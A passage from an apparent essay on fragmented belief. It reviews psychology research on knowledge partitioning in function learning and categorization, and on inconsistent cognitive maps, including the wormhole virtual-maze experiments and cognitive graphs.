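After each training problem, AEGLE learns from its error. Suppose the problem is a fire to be controlled with x = 8. The right answer is 9, so the rising line is wrong by 6 and the falling line by 24. The model strengthens the link between examples like this one and the rising line, and weakens their link to the falling line. It also shifts attention toward features that help it pick the right line. In Maya's training, the label is a very good guide to which line is right, so a model trained on her examples could learn to attend to the label even though it doesn't affect the right answer.

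Unlike POLE, AEGLE also corrects the lines themselves. Leaving aside a term for momentum, the change in a line's slope is proportional to

error × probability of using the line × x.

At the highest attention setting in the table, the model uses the rising line for this problem 99 percent of the time and the falling line 1 percent. The falling line's error is four times the rising line's, but the correction to its slope is only about 4 percent as large. Evidence under one label therefore barely changes the line the model uses under the other.

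Egan argued that a model of a divided mind has to specify which fragments receive new evidence, and this equation does. Elga and Rayo's access tables don't show which row applies when a person is in a new situation. In AEGLE, the gating network determines the row by how similar the situation is to stored examples. If we knew the model's attention settings, we could predict what it would do with a wind of 6 or a third label.

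### Testing POLE against its rivals

POLE predicts that when someone answers the same question many times, the answers will gather around two values with few in between, because the person picks one line each time. If Maya mixed her two lines equally instead, her answers would all be near 0, because 25 − 5x and 5x − 25 always average to 0. With the 89 percent setting, she would answer −15 most of the time and 15 occasionally, so her average would be about −12, an answer she never gives. Kalish and colleagues report three experiments that support the prediction of several clusters.

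Research on fear learning suggests something similar. In *A Mixture of Experts in Associative Generalization*, Lee, Lovibond and colleagues consider people who have learned that an aqua rectangle leads to a shock and a slightly greener one doesn't. Some expect a shock from colors that resemble the aqua rectangle, while others apply the rule that a bluer color makes a shock more likely. Lee and colleagues found that a model that switches between rules describes people's expectations better than one that averages the rules.

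Harris and Minda say that experiments have generally counted against models that fit one mathematical function to all the examples. Models based on stored examples do better, but they can't account for the separate clusters of predictions people make after learning several functions at once. POLE accounts for these clusters and, according to Kalish and colleagues, for the standard findings on function learning.

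But Harris and Minda doubt how much POLE's successes prove. Its predictions are extremely sensitive to its starting conditions, and some of its settings interact in ways that are hard to see. Even with help from Kalish and part of the original program, Harris could not get his own version to match the published behavior without radical changes to the reported settings.

Their other model, SEGLE, groups examples into clusters instead of storing each one. Harris and Minda tested more than 20,000 versions of it, with randomly chosen settings, on seven functions. The functions' order of difficulty matched people's in over 21 percent of the versions, and the rising line was easier than the falling one in 94.5 percent. This last result fits the difference between the third and fourth experiments, but the model doesn't explain it, because in the design they describe, the lines start with random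 slopes that average +1. They chose that average because people find rising lines easier, and it means roughly 69 percent of the lines slope upward before any training.

SEGLE's simulations also don't include a case like Maya's. In one, the training examples have a gap in the middle, and the model's predictions jump from one line to another inside the gap. The model is consistent because the input determines which line applies. In another, a cue selects between two curves, but the cue changes the right answer, so a model that uses it has learned its task correctly.

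Evidence that knowledge is split into several parcels also doesn't show that each parcel is a straight line. Other researchers had drawn both conclusions from the partitioning results, but *Using knowledge partitioning to investigate the psychological plausibility of mixtures of experts* treats them as separate claims. Maya could have learned half a parabola under each label and still used the wrong half in the transfer test.

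### Forecasting a moving target

In *Knowledge partitioning in forecasting*, Yang and Lee replaced the U-shaped curve with a sine wave. Participants predicted the position of a target that moved along the wave from trial to trial. For one group, a context cue varied systematically with the target's movement, and for the other it appeared at random. Both groups learned to predict the target well.

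On the transfer tests, some people in the systematic group relied on the cue. Others in that group, along with everyone in the random group, relied on their grasp of the function. So a systematic cue allowed people to partition but didn't force them to.

Yang and Lee also found that the same person might use the cue in one transfer phase and not in another, which earlier studies of knowledge partitioning had not found. An access table with one row for each cue doesn't fit such a person. Adding a row for each phase would only restate what she did, unless we knew why she changed. She may have had both a picture of the whole wave and cue-dependent responses, and moved between them. If so, partitioned knowledge can exist alongside an integrated picture of the same thing, and a contradictory answer on one test doesn't show that the person lacks that picture.

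### Are these predictions beliefs?

Maya has practiced giving numbers and receiving corrections, so she may have acquired something closer to a skill than a belief, like the cyclist's ability to turn right by steering left. Her answer that a back-burn will spread slowly would then only look like a belief about the fire. Her conflicting answers would be evidence of a divided skill, and fragmentation theorists would need another example of divided belief.

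Gradual learning favors the view that she has a skill. According to Anderson and Seow's *Discontinuities in function learning*, most models of function learning, including POLE, treat the learning as gradual and continuous. A learner who adjusts slightly after every error need never form a general opinion about wind and fire. In Yang and Lee's study, too, a model based on associations explained the responses better than one based on rules. We also can't infer belief from the influence of an irrelevant label, since such a label might divide a skill as well. Gupta and Taylor tested this by having people practice one eight-item sequence of movements, some in a single context and others in alternating contexts.

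Anderson and Seow contrast the gradual models with Brehmer's 1974 proposal that people test hypotheses until they find a suitable rule. Someone who does this has at least a tentative opinion about how the two quantities are related, which supports the case for belief. In an experiment reported in *Structure learning and the Occam's razor principle*, participants who had learned linear and quadratic functions correctly identified their shapes when asked afterward. Their predictions also usually fitted a function of the right general kind. These people could describe what they had learned, which cyclists often can't do. But they seem to have grasped the curve as a whole, so their reports don't show what a person like Maya would say about her two halves.

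Maya may have no belief in a general rule corresponding to "25 − 5x" and still believe, each time she answers, that *this* fire will spread slowly. We can test that as we tested the confused witness, by changing what she wants. Suppose the experimenter announces at the transfer test that he will now pay for misleading answers. If Maya immediately starts giving high speeds where she would have given low ones, she can use her information for a new purpose, as we expect of a belief. If she has to learn the task again, she has only a habit of responding. Most people could probably switch at once, so it is reasonable to call the individual predictions beliefs even if the ability that produces them is a skill.

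Those beliefs contradict each other only if Maya also thinks the label is irrelevant. An experimenter could tell her that it is irrelevant before the transfer test and check that she accepted this. If she then predicted a slow fire under one label and a fast fire under the other in the same wind, we could no longer explain her answers by saying that she consistently believes the two kinds of fire behave differently.

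## Sorting objects by rules that change with context

Contradictory answers are easier to spot when people sort objects into two categories than when they predict a fire's speed, because a prediction can be slightly wrong but a sorted object must go in one category or the other. In *Knowledge partitioning in categorization*, Yang and Lewandowsky (2004) asked people to sort shapes using a context cue. The cue indicated which of two partial boundaries between the categories applied, but it did not predict the right category. Many participants learned a separate rule for each context. The pair had already reported four such experiments in *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* (2003).

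### A stripe with two edges

In the 2004 experiments, each shape was a colored rectangle with a vertical bar inside it. Its category depended on the rectangle's height and the bar's distance from the left side, and its color was the context cue. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a rectangle belongs to category A if its height minus the bar's distance is between −20 and 20 millimeters, and to category B otherwise. On a graph of height against distance, category A is a diagonal stripe with B on both sides.

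During training, Maya sees green rectangles only near the lower edge of the stripe, with differences from −40 to 0, and red ones only near the upper edge, with differences from 0 to 40. Half the rectangles of each color belong to A, so she can't infer the category from color alone. But she can get every training item right with two rules. A green rectangle is an A if its difference is above −20, and a red one is an A if its difference is below 20.

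| Difference | Answer from the whole stripe | Maya's answer if it is green | Maya's answer if it is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | B | B | A |
| −10 | A | A | A |
| 10 | A | A | A |
| 50 | B | A | B |

The transfer test included new shapes from beyond both edges, shown in both colors. People who had learned the whole stripe gave the same answer each time. About a third of the participants in the 2003 and 2004 experiments switched answers with the context, as Maya does. A slightly larger group ignored the context, and the researchers couldn't identify the strategy of the rest.

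When Maya puts a red rectangle with a difference of 50 in category B, she shows she knows about the upper edge. If that knowledge affected her judgment of green rectangles, she should at least hesitate over a green one of the same shape. *Context-Gated Knowledge Partitioning in Categorization* found no such influence among people who partitioned, and concluded that partitioning "can be complete". The result was even clearer in a follow-up experiment with the same layout, where people who partitioned called a shape an A more often the farther it lay inside the edge they were using, even when it lay well past the other edge.

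### What a model has to store

An *exemplar model* stores each training example with its category and sorts a new object by its similarity to the stored ones. Yang and Lewandowsky tested an exemplar model called ALCOVE, which also learns how much attention to give each feature. ALCOVE could not reproduce the answers of people who partitioned.

Suppose a model of this kind has stored four rectangles: green ones with differences of −30 (B) and −10 (A) millimeters, and red ones with differences of 10 (A) and 30 (B). It must now classify a green rectangle with a difference of 50. Similarity is exp(−0.1 × distance), and the chance of answering A is the A examples' share of the total similarity. If the model ignores color, the closest example is the red B, and the chance of answering A is 13 percent. If a mismatch in color adds 100 millimeters to the distance, the red examples have almost no effect.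 The closer green example is an A, so the chance rises to 88 percent.

So an exemplar model could answer as Maya does if it paid enough attention to color. But ALCOVE adjusts its attention to predict the category better, and color is not correlated with the category. *Learning the context of a category* (Navarro, 2010) explains that ALCOVE therefore learns to ignore color. In the four-rectangle example, attending to color would raise the chance of a right answer on a training item by less than two percentage points.

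ATRIUM, the model that did fit, is a mixture of experts, like the population of straight lines used to model function learning, but it combines rules with stored examples. Yang and Lewandowsky attribute its success to the assumption that people memorize both an example and how to classify it. ALCOVE links a stored green rectangle only to its category. ATRIUM also links it to the rule for the lower edge, so color can select a rule even though it is useless for selecting a category.

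Navarro finds this only a partial explanation. To fit the results, Yang and Lewandowsky gave ATRIUM two rule modules before training began, so the model had to learn only when to use each one. The model therefore explains how Maya comes to connect her rules with colors, but not why she has two rules.

### Splitting by color as a reasonable inference

Navarro presented an alternative at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. His model sorts training examples into clusters without fixing the number of clusters in advance. It is Bayesian, which means that it starts with probabilities for the possible groupings and revises them as examples come in. To decide whether an example belongs in a cluster, it considers the cluster's size and how well the example's features, category and color match those already there. The color part of the calculation is

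(examples in the cluster with the same color + γ) / (all examples in the cluster + 2γ).

The number γ controls how easily a second color can join a cluster. Suppose a cluster contains ten green As and the next object is a red A. If γ is 0.1, the formula gives 0.1/10.2, or about 1 percent. If γ is 10, it gives 10/30, or about 33 percent. For an empty cluster, it gives 50 percent for either value of γ. A low γ therefore favors putting the red A in its own cluster, while a high γ makes its color matter much less.

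Navarro ran the model on forty examples laid out like Maya's. When γ was below about 3.7, the model strongly favored four clusters, one for each combination of color and category. When γ was higher, it favored three, with the red and green As merged and the two groups of Bs still separate on opposite sides of the stripe. A low γ also made the model generalize separately for each color, as Maya does. The model accounted for 82 percent of the variance in the answers of people who were sensitive to context when γ was 0 and there were four clusters, and 74 percent in everyone else's answers when γ was 10 and there were three.

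He then let the model infer γ from the examples. When color varied systematically with position, the model assigned 97 percent of the probability to groupings close to the four-cluster one. When he shuffled the colors at random, it assigned 57 percent to groupings close to the three-cluster one. Similarly, in one of Yang and Lewandowsky's experiments, nobody partitioned when the colors were random. A learner who notices that green rectangles all come from one region has some reason to suspect that color matters.

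The model wrongly predicted how people would differ from one another. Random colors gave the model less information about γ than systematic ones did, so learners without a prior bias should have varied more when the colors were random. But people varied only when the colors were systematic. Navarro concludes that people start with a strong bias toward rules that hold in every context.

If Navarro is right, Maya may consistently believe that the two colors follow different rules, just as she might have believed that back-burns and other fires do. She never saw a green rectangle above the stripe. *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli* points out that people could learn this task perfectly either by ignoring the context or by using a different partial rule in each context. If Maya does believe the colors follow different rules, a single set of possible worlds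 can represent everything she believes about the rectangles, so she needs only one fragment on the dispositional reading.

The fire commanders are a better case of contradictory belief, because the reason someone lit a fire doesn't affect how it spreads. Navarro agrees that they were wrong to tie their predictions to the label, but he thinks a small change to the example would make them right. If the two contexts were a forest and a tire yard, the fires would have different fuel, and an expert *should* keep separate theories of them.

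The sorting experiments show that people can learn something under one cue and not use it under another. The architectural reading predicts this result, but the result doesn't require separate stores. Navarro's model produces it from a single set of probabilities in which color is just another feature.

### When people partition and how many do

The follow-up experiments tested what makes people partition by varying the shapes and how easily people could put the rule into words. Some shapes had features that people can easily attend to one at a time, such as the size of a circle and the angle of a line inside it. Others had features that people tend to see as a whole, such as a rectangle's height and width. People partitioned in three of the four conditions. They did not partition when the shapes were plain rectangles and the rule was easy to state, and they learned this task much better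 than the others.

The researchers then tried to make the plain rectangles harder to sort. Tilting them by ten degrees did not slow learning and produced no clear partitioning, but reversing the slope of the category boundaries slowed learning, and partitioning appeared. People had also shown no partitioning in function learning when they quickly learned a rising line. The researchers concluded that people partition when a task is hard enough to make them look for a way to simplify it.

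This is plausible, but the evidence from sorting is limited. Only 13 people learned the reversed version well enough to be analyzed, and three of them partitioned completely. In the four-condition experiment, the effect of context did not differ significantly between conditions, so the plain rectangles may not have been a real exception.

Partitioning also occurs when the right answer is partly a matter of chance. Little and Lewandowsky (2006), in *Knowledge Partitioning in Multiple Cue Probability Learning*, trained people to predict a figure's category from how heavily it was shaded, though the shading only made a category more or less likely. Color was again irrelevant. Some participants ignored it, while others chose category A more often as the shading increased in one color and less often as it increased in the other. Even the best rule sometimes gives the wrong answer in such a task,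 so an occasional mistake gives a learner little reason to look for a better rule.

| Experiments | Partitioned completely | Ignored the context | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up with various shapes (100 people analyzed) | 14 | 58 | 17 partitioned partly, 11 unclear |
| Shading, first experiment (20 people trained) | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Shading, second experiment (20 people trained) | 6 | 6 | 8 |

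In the follow-up, people who ignored the context outnumbered complete partitioners by about four to one, although the experimenters had designed the task to encourage partitioning. These experiments show that people can keep rules apart in this way, but not that they store most of their beliefs in separate parcels. Someone who kept rules for rectangles apart might not partition anything else.

People who don't partition by context may still hold conflicting rules. In the fear-learning experiment of Lee and colleagues, where people learned that one color led to a shock, 78 participants also rated two rules for predicting shocks on a scale from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (100). Those who preferred the rule based on similarity rated it 85 on average and the rival rule 49. These ratings add up to more than 100, which would be incoherent if they were probabilities, because the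 rules conflict for some colors. But the scale did not ask for probabilities, and a rating near the middle may express doubt more than belief.

The order of practice may also matter. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) describes a neural network in which connections strengthen between units that are active together. If the input from one trial carries over into the next, the network keeps the tasks apart more easily when it practices each one in a separate block than when the tasks are mixed. But the follow-up experiments with shapes mixed the colors at random during training, and some people still partitioned.

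### Undoing a partition

Maya could replace her two rules with one if someone showed her the whole stripe, but people don't always adopt a better rule when they see it. The novices who had learned a shortcut for predicting fires kept using it after seeing a diagram of how to combine wind and slope. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe mixed results from other fields. After 500 sessions of mental multiplication, one person learned a more efficient technique and became much faster almost at once. Radiologists became less accurate for a while when they switched from recognizing patterns to reasoning about the features they saw.

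Kalish, Lewandowsky and Davies (2005), in *Error-driven knowledge restructuring in categorization*, tried to reconcile such results in three experiments. People changed strategy only when their old one led to errors and someone also pointed out an alternative. On this account, Maya should be slow to give up her two rules, since they never led her to errors in training.

People sometimes change strategy even when they haven't made errors. *Investigating re-representation through categorisation* (Dekel, Goldwater and Burns, 2018) describes a 2011 experiment by Sewell and Lewandowsky in which either of two strategies gave accurate answers. After an explicit hint, people switched fairly quickly and without further training. Dekel and colleagues extended the task to a subject that draws on more background knowledge and got contrasting results.

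Background knowledge can also help people change how they sort. In *Ad hoc category restructuring*, participants learned to sort words into categories that seemed arbitrary but had a hidden theme, in the way that "passport" and "toothbrush" are both things to pack for a trip. When the experimenters revealed the themes at the end of training, participants switched from the sorting they had learned. They already had the knowledge they needed and only had to see that it applied.

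To replace her two rules with the stripe, Maya would have to consider both edges together, which may be difficult even if she remembers each one perfectly. In *Attention and Working Memory Capacity*, Sewell and Lewandowsky (2012) studied a task in which people had to reorganize partial knowledge of categories. How well they did was related to their working memory capacity, roughly how much they could hold in mind and use at once. This suggests that limited capacity is one reason some people keep their knowledge divided even after they have learned everything they need to combine it. The result is compatible with Egan's argument that even a mind with unlimited processing power might do better divided.

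## Inconsistent mental maps of cities, countries and virtual mazes

Psychologists often describe memory for places as a *cognitive map*. On the strongest version of this idea, a person stores all the places she knows in one flat layout, and can use it to work out the distance and direction between any two of them. This is the unified picture of belief applied to space. The layout may be badly wrong, but it can't be inconsistent, because there is always a possible world that fits it.

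This hypothesis is easier to test than most claims about belief, because directions and distances on a flat map follow fixed rules. The direction from A to B is opposite to the direction from B to A. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Going from A to C by way of B is never shorter than going straight there. If someone's judgments regularly break these rules, they probably don't all come from one flat map.

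### San Diego and Reno

Reno, Nevada, is northwest of San Diego, California, but most people think it is northeast. California slants so far to the southeast that San Diego lies east of Reno. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, discovered the error by having people draw the direction from one city to another on a circle with north marked at the top.

Stevens and Coupe explained the error by proposing that people store the direction between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. Someone who needs the direction from San Diego to Reno has to infer it from the states' positions. California is west of Nevada, so she wrongly concludes that San Diego is west of Reno. People similarly put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, because Maine borders Canada and Oregon doesn't. Stevens and Coupe found the same kind of error when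 people had just learned an artificial map, so the error doesn't depend on years of half-remembered geography.

Response times also suggest that people use larger units, such as countries and states, when they compare locations. Barbara Tversky's *Distortions in Cognitive Maps* (1992) describes an experiment in which British participants judged which of two places was farther north. They answered faster when the places were in different countries, even if those places were closer together than pairs within one country. In another experiment, on cities in Minnesota and North Dakota, people took longer to compare cities that were close together, but only if both were in the same state. If people read every answer off a single mental map, close pairs should be harder to compare whether or not a border separates them.

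A person can misplace Reno without contradicting herself, though. Her map may be consistent but false, with the border between California and Nevada running straight north and south. Or she may have stored nothing false. California is mostly west of Nevada, and her only mistake may be what she infers from this.

If she could also draw California accurately, with San Diego at the bottom right and Reno just outside the bend in the border, her drawing would put Reno west of San Diego, contradicting her answer that it is to the east. An access table for her would then need separate rows for drawing the state and for judging directions between cities.

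### Continents in line and streets at right angles

*Distortions in Memory for Maps* (Tversky, 1981) found two further kinds of error in Stanford students. In *alignment*, people remember neighboring things as more in line with each other than they are. They place Europe too far south, level with the United States, and South America too far west, directly under North America. In *rotation*, people remember a tilted thing as more upright than it is. The San Francisco Bay runs northwest to southeast, but many students remembered it as running north to south.

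| What students judged | Correct answer | Common mistake | How many made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction between Philadelphia and Rome | Rome is farther north | Rome is farther south | 78% of 59 |
| Direction between Miami and Lima | Lima is farther east | Lima is farther west | 86% of 51 |
| Direction between Berkeley and Palo Alto | Berkeley is farther west | Berkeley is farther east | 72% of 95 |
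| How to place a cutout of South America | tilted | upright | 75% of 60 |
| A local street crossing at 60 degrees | 60 degrees | 90 degrees | all 45 whose sketches were usable |

These errors could come from a distorted map in memory. Tversky showed 115 students an accurate map of the Americas and an altered one that put the two continents more in line, and 65 percent thought the altered map looked more correct. They didn't need to infer anything about particular cities to make that choice. Some distortions may also have a biological cause. Grid cells, brain cells that help an animal keep track of where it is, fire in a warped pattern when a rat is in a trapezoidal enclosure. According to Norwegian SciTech News' *Our mental maps are distorted by changed boundaries*, a virtual reality experiment found similar distortions in what people remember.

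But people's answers seem to depend on the task as well as the map in memory. In another of Tversky's experiments, 24 students studied artificial maps for a minute each. They made slightly more alignment and rotation errors when they drew the direction between two cities than when they sketched the whole map, which required them to fit all the cities together. She concluded that people may distort a layout when they store it, when they answer a question about it, or both.

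Tversky ended her paper by suggesting that "Cognitive maps may be impossible figures", drawings like the endless staircase whose parts can't belong to one object. Most of her results don't show this. She asked different groups different questions, so we can't tell whether any one student gave incompatible answers. Someone who thinks Europe is at the same latitude as the United States is mistaken, but the belief is consistent, because the world could have been arranged that way.

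Her data on local streets come closer to a contradiction. One street crossed the main road, El Camino Real, at 60 degrees and another crossed it at 115, but students usually remembered both crossings as right angles. If we measure both angles from the same end of El Camino and extend the streets in straight lines, they form a triangle with it whose angles are 60, 65 and 55 degrees. On the mental map of a student who remembers both crossings as right angles, the streets are parallel. That layout is possible. The student's memories would contradict each other only if she also remembered the two streets meeting at a corner, because no flat map could include both that corner and the two right angles.

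### Three right angles in one triangle

In *Inconsistency in Spatial Knowledge* (1983), Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked people to estimate the angles at three street crossings that together formed a triangle. The estimates leaned toward 90 degrees and added up to more than the 180 degrees in a triangle.

The corners of a flat triangle add up to 180 degrees. If all three are exactly 90 degrees, they add up to 270, and even at 70 degrees each they add up to 210. (A triangle on a globe can have three right angles, but on Earth it would cover an eighth of the planet.) A single map can be distorted in any number of ways, but if it is flat and its streets are straight, widening one corner of a triangle must narrow at least one other.

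Moar and Bower also compared the directions people gave from one place to another with those they gave for the way back, and the two didn't match. Suppose Maya imagines going from the station to the museum and points 40 degrees east of north. On a flat map, the way back is in the opposite direction, at 220 degrees. If she points to 200 instead, her two answers imply different positions for the museum.

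One pair of answers like this might be noise, since people estimate directions poorly and Maya might point to 40 degrees today and 60 tomorrow. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, though. Suppose 25 people each estimate three angles of 60 degrees, with independent errors of typically about 15 degrees. The correct total is 180 degrees. One person's total will typically be off by about 26 degrees, but the group's average total will be off by only about 5. An average total of 240 would therefore be much too high to be explained by chance.

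A systematic error still doesn't prove that anyone has contradictory beliefs. Suppose Maya is sure that three streets form a long, narrow triangle but can't remember which corner is sharp, so she considers three layouts equally likely.

| | First corner | Second corner | Third corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | 85° | 85° | 10° | 180° |
| Layout 2 | 85° | 10° | 85° | 180° |
| Layout 3 | 10° | 85° | 85° | 180° |
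| Most likely value | 85° | 85° | 85° | 255° |

If an experimenter asks about each corner separately and she gives the angle she thinks most likely, her answers add up to 255 degrees, even though she has one coherent set of probabilities and every layout she thinks possible is a proper triangle. As in the preface paradox, each answer is reasonable, but they can't all be right. If she gave her expected value for each corner instead, she would say 60 degrees each time, and the total would be 180.

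This defence works only if Maya is unsure. As with Lewis's three claims about Princeton, she can consistently be two-thirds confident in each answer, but not 90 percent confident in each. An experimenter who wanted to find contradictory beliefs would therefore have to ask people how sure they were of each angle.

### A distorted map, a rule of thumb or several maps

Three explanations of these errors make different predictions. A person may have one distorted map. She may instead apply a rule of thumb when she answers, such as "streets cross at right angles". Or she may have several partial maps that are each consistent but don't fit together.

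| Explanation | Three angles of a triangle | Directions there and back | What can change an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One distorted map | add up to 180° | opposite | new learning |
| Rule of thumb | can exceed 180° | may not be opposite | how someone asks the question |
| Several partial maps | can exceed 180° if the corners are on different maps | may not be opposite if each place calls up a different map | which map the starting place or task calls up |

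Moar and Bower's results count against a single distorted map, at least for people who are confident in their answers, but they don't settle which of the other two explanations is right. The impossible triangle would result either from a rule of thumb that shifts every crossing toward 90 degrees or from separate small maps of each crossing that are all slightly wrong. The rule of thumb does give a reason why the errors lean toward 90 degrees. Moar, Hamer and Woods (1983), in *The Role of Grid Schemata in Memory for Large-scale Environments*, considered the related idea that a ready-made grid pattern affects how people remember a city.

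Some results suggest that inconsistencies arise when people answer. In an experiment that Tversky describes, people in Ann Arbor, Michigan, estimated distances between American cities from San Francisco to New York. Some imagined being on the east coast and others on the west coast. Both groups exaggerated distances near their imagined location relative to those farther away. The experimenters assigned the viewpoints at random, so the two groups are unlikely to have stored different maps beforehand.

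Landmarks have a similar effect. Students at Arizona State University judged an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark was to the building. No map can show two different distances between the same two places. But Tversky thinks that someone asked both questions at once would probably give the same distance twice, because she knows that distances don't depend on where you start.

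Tversky later suggested replacing the metaphor of a map with that of a *cognitive collage*, made of pieces of information that need not fit together. But she argues in *Cognitive Maps, Cognitive Collages, and Spatial Mental Models*, first published in 1993, that people do seem to have coherent pictures of some simple or familiar places, which they can use to draw inferences or imagine another viewpoint, though perhaps not to judge distances accurately. On this view, a person may have a coherent picture of her own street but only a collage of the rest of the city.

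### Walking through a wormhole

In the studies of cities, experimenters couldn't control what people had learned, so Warren, Rothman and colleagues built a virtual maze that no accurate flat map could fit (*Wormholes in virtual space*, 2017). Participants walked around a large room in headsets that showed a hedge maze with a home position and eight objects, including a cactus and a bookcase. They could see only one object at a time.

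For twenty participants, the maze contained two "wormholes", which were invisible doorways in the corridors. When a participant walked through one, the program rotated the maze by 90 degrees and moved her to another part of it, six or ten meters away. The view was the same on both sides, so she didn't notice the jump. If she walked from home to the bookcase and then through the wormhole to the cactus, the cactus was in a different part of the real room than when she walked to it directly.

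Another nineteen participants learned an ordinary version of the maze. Everyone explored for eight minutes and then practiced walking from home to each object along direct paths without wormholes. This practice gave both groups enough information to build an accurate flat map of where the objects were.

Roughly half of each group then walked between objects through the corridors. The others walked from home to one object, where the maze vanished and left only bare ground. They had to walk straight to where they remembered another object was.

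| | Ordinary maze | Wormhole maze |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts to learn each object | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| Test walks that used the wormhole route, or the matching route in the ordinary maze | 28% | 84% |
| Average length of these walks | 12.3 m | 6.4 m |
| Average error of shortcuts, measured toward the wormhole position | 4° | 37° |
| Average mismatch between shortcuts there and back | 9° | 75° |

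People learned the impossible maze about as easily as the ordinary one. When they took shortcuts, they walked toward the place where the target would have been if they had gone through the wormhole. Someone who relied entirely on the wormhole would have been 45 degrees off course, and the average error was 37 degrees. The shortcut from the bookcase to the cactus was also far from the reverse of the shortcut from the cactus to the bookcase.

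A second experiment tested whether the wormholes could change the spatial order in which one person remembered objects. Eleven people took shortcuts from the same starting object to a target near a wormhole's exit and to an object on each side of that target. In 66 percent of cases, the target's remembered direction moved past that of one of its neighbors.

Nobody in the first experiment mentioned the wormholes or anything else odd about the space, and only one person in the second reported "wrinkles". Participants in the first experiment's shortcut groups drew the maze afterward. Those who had learned the wormhole version willingly drew a flat map without crossing paths, though any accurate map of their maze would have needed them.

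### The cognitive graph

Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a *cognitive graph*, a network of places joined by paths, with approximate path lengths and approximate angles at junctions. The graph doesn't assign the places positions in an overall layout, so the lengths and angles need not agree with one another.

Suppose Maya remembers three straight paths. The path from home to the cactus is 6 meters, and the path from home to the bookcase is 3. The path from the bookcase to the cactus is only 2 meters because it passes through a wormhole she hasn't noticed. Going to the cactus by way of the bookcase is therefore 5 meters, shorter than the straight path from home. We can't draw a flat triangle with sides of 6, 3 and 2, but a graph can store all three distances.

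A graph is enough to get around with. Maya can compare routes by adding up their lengths, and she can work out a rough shortcut from a remembered route. If the route she remembers to the cactus goes three meters ahead and then four meters to the right, she can walk about five meters diagonally instead. An earlier study, *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs* (Chrastil and Warren, 2014), supports the idea that people know roughly how long paths are. People in the study usually took the shortest route in distance rather than an equally simple but longer one. They weren't just repeating old trips, because their most common routes were ones they had never walked during learning.

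The graph also helps explain why people missed the wormholes. As you walk, you keep a rough running estimate of where you are. Warren and colleagues suggest that you reset it when you recognize a place. When Maya comes out of the wormhole and sees the cactus, she assumes she is back at it and restarts her estimate from there. She never compares where her steps should have brought her with where the cactus was before.

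Unlike Bendaña and Mandelbaum's stores, a single cognitive graph can hold incompatible lengths, because nothing checks them against each other. If Warren and colleagues are right, the mind can hold contradictory information without keeping it in separate stores.

### Could one bent map explain the shortcuts?

Warren and colleagues argue that no single map, however distorted, can explain their results. If people had averaged the cactus's two positions in the room, for example, their shortcuts would have pointed about midway between them. Instead, the shortcuts pointed 83 percent of the way toward the wormhole position in the first experiment and 94 percent in the second.

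This is a good argument against averaging, but other distorted maps are harder to exclude. Suppose, to simplify, that the paths from home to the cactus and the bookcase are equally long and meet at a right angle. At the cactus, the correct direction to the bookcase is 45 degrees from the direction home. With an error of 37 degrees, Maya walks at 82 degrees from the direction home, and she makes the matching error at the bookcase. A flat triangle can have these two angles of 82 degrees if its third angle, at home, is 16 degrees.

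| | Angle at home | Angle at the cactus | Angle at the bookcase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flat layout | 90° | 45° | 45° | 180° |
| One bent map | 16° | 82° | 82° | 180° |
| Cognitive graph | 90° | 82° | 82° | 254° |

The bent map brings the two objects close together, which fits the short path through the wormhole. If Maya takes her bearings from the corridor she has just walked, this map predicts her errors in both directions. Her shortcuts there and back look incompatible only if we assume she keeps a fixed sense of direction in the room. She can also walk correctly from home to the cactus, because she only has to follow a corridor she can see.

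A bent map can also explain the changes of order in the second experiment, because the map itself can have the objects in the wrong order. Some people in the first experiment drew flat maps in which neighboring objects had switched places. Researchers have since fitted a distorted flat map to Warren and colleagues' data, and it predicted the data about as well as the graph did.

Another wormhole experiment favors separate maps for separate regions. *Pointing Errors in Non-Metric Virtual Environments* (Glennerster, 2020) compares models of people's pointing errors in a virtual environment. A model with one distorted space fitted the errors less well than a model that could also rotate regions of the space independently, as if each region had its own small map. But independent rotations give a model more ways to fit any set of errors, so the better fit is convincing only if the comparison accounts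 for that flexibility.

Moar and Bower's triangle would be a good way to tell a bent map from a graph in the wormhole maze. Warren and colleagues' participants took shortcuts only from objects, never from home. In the new test, the maze would vanish while Maya stood at home, and she would point to both objects. The angle between them should be narrow if she was using a bent map and roughly a right angle if she was using a graph. One flat map could not produce a right angle at home and 82 degrees at each object.

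### When a wrong map is a contradictory belief

Elga and Rayo cite Tversky's later work and the knowledge-partitioning experiments as evidence that people have fragmented spatial representations. They do so while discussing Andy, an invented character based on Lewis. Andy treats London's Charing Cross Road as running east–west when he walks to Leicester Square, and as running north–south when he takes the train there.

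Much of the research Tversky reviews is weak evidence for minds like Andy's, because a student who puts Rome south of Philadelphia may do so every time, whereas Andy would give one answer on foot and the opposite one on the train. Moar and Bower's triangles and the wormhole shortcuts are closer to Andy's case, because they involve conflicts between answers that should be consistent. Warren and colleagues mention riding the subway as an everyday wormhole, since a passenger goes underground in one place and comes up in another without seeing what lies between. Lewis may have acquired one of his two pictures of Princeton in a similar way, from the train.

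If the graph is right, we can write an access table for someone who has learned the wormhole maze.

| Elicitation condition | Where she takes the cactus to be |
|---|---|
| Setting out from home | at the end of the direct path |
| Setting out from the bookcase | at its wormhole position |

Norby's triviality objection doesn't apply, because we know where she starts before she moves. The table also works if she calculates the direction on the spot.

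The two rows contradict each other only if she also believes that the maze is an ordinary space where objects stay put. The bookcase is a short walk from the cactus in the wormhole maze, and everything she remembers about individual paths may be roughly true. Those paths can't all exist in ordinary flat space, but they can exist in a computer program that moves people around. She very probably does believe the maze is an ordinary space, since almost nobody noticed anything strange and people drew the maze as if it were flat.

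Moar and Bower's participants are a simpler case, because they knew that real streets don't move. A participant who was confident of all three angles and would rely on each when giving directions had beliefs that couldn't all be true, but one who would have said "about 90, but I'm guessing" had only rough estimates.

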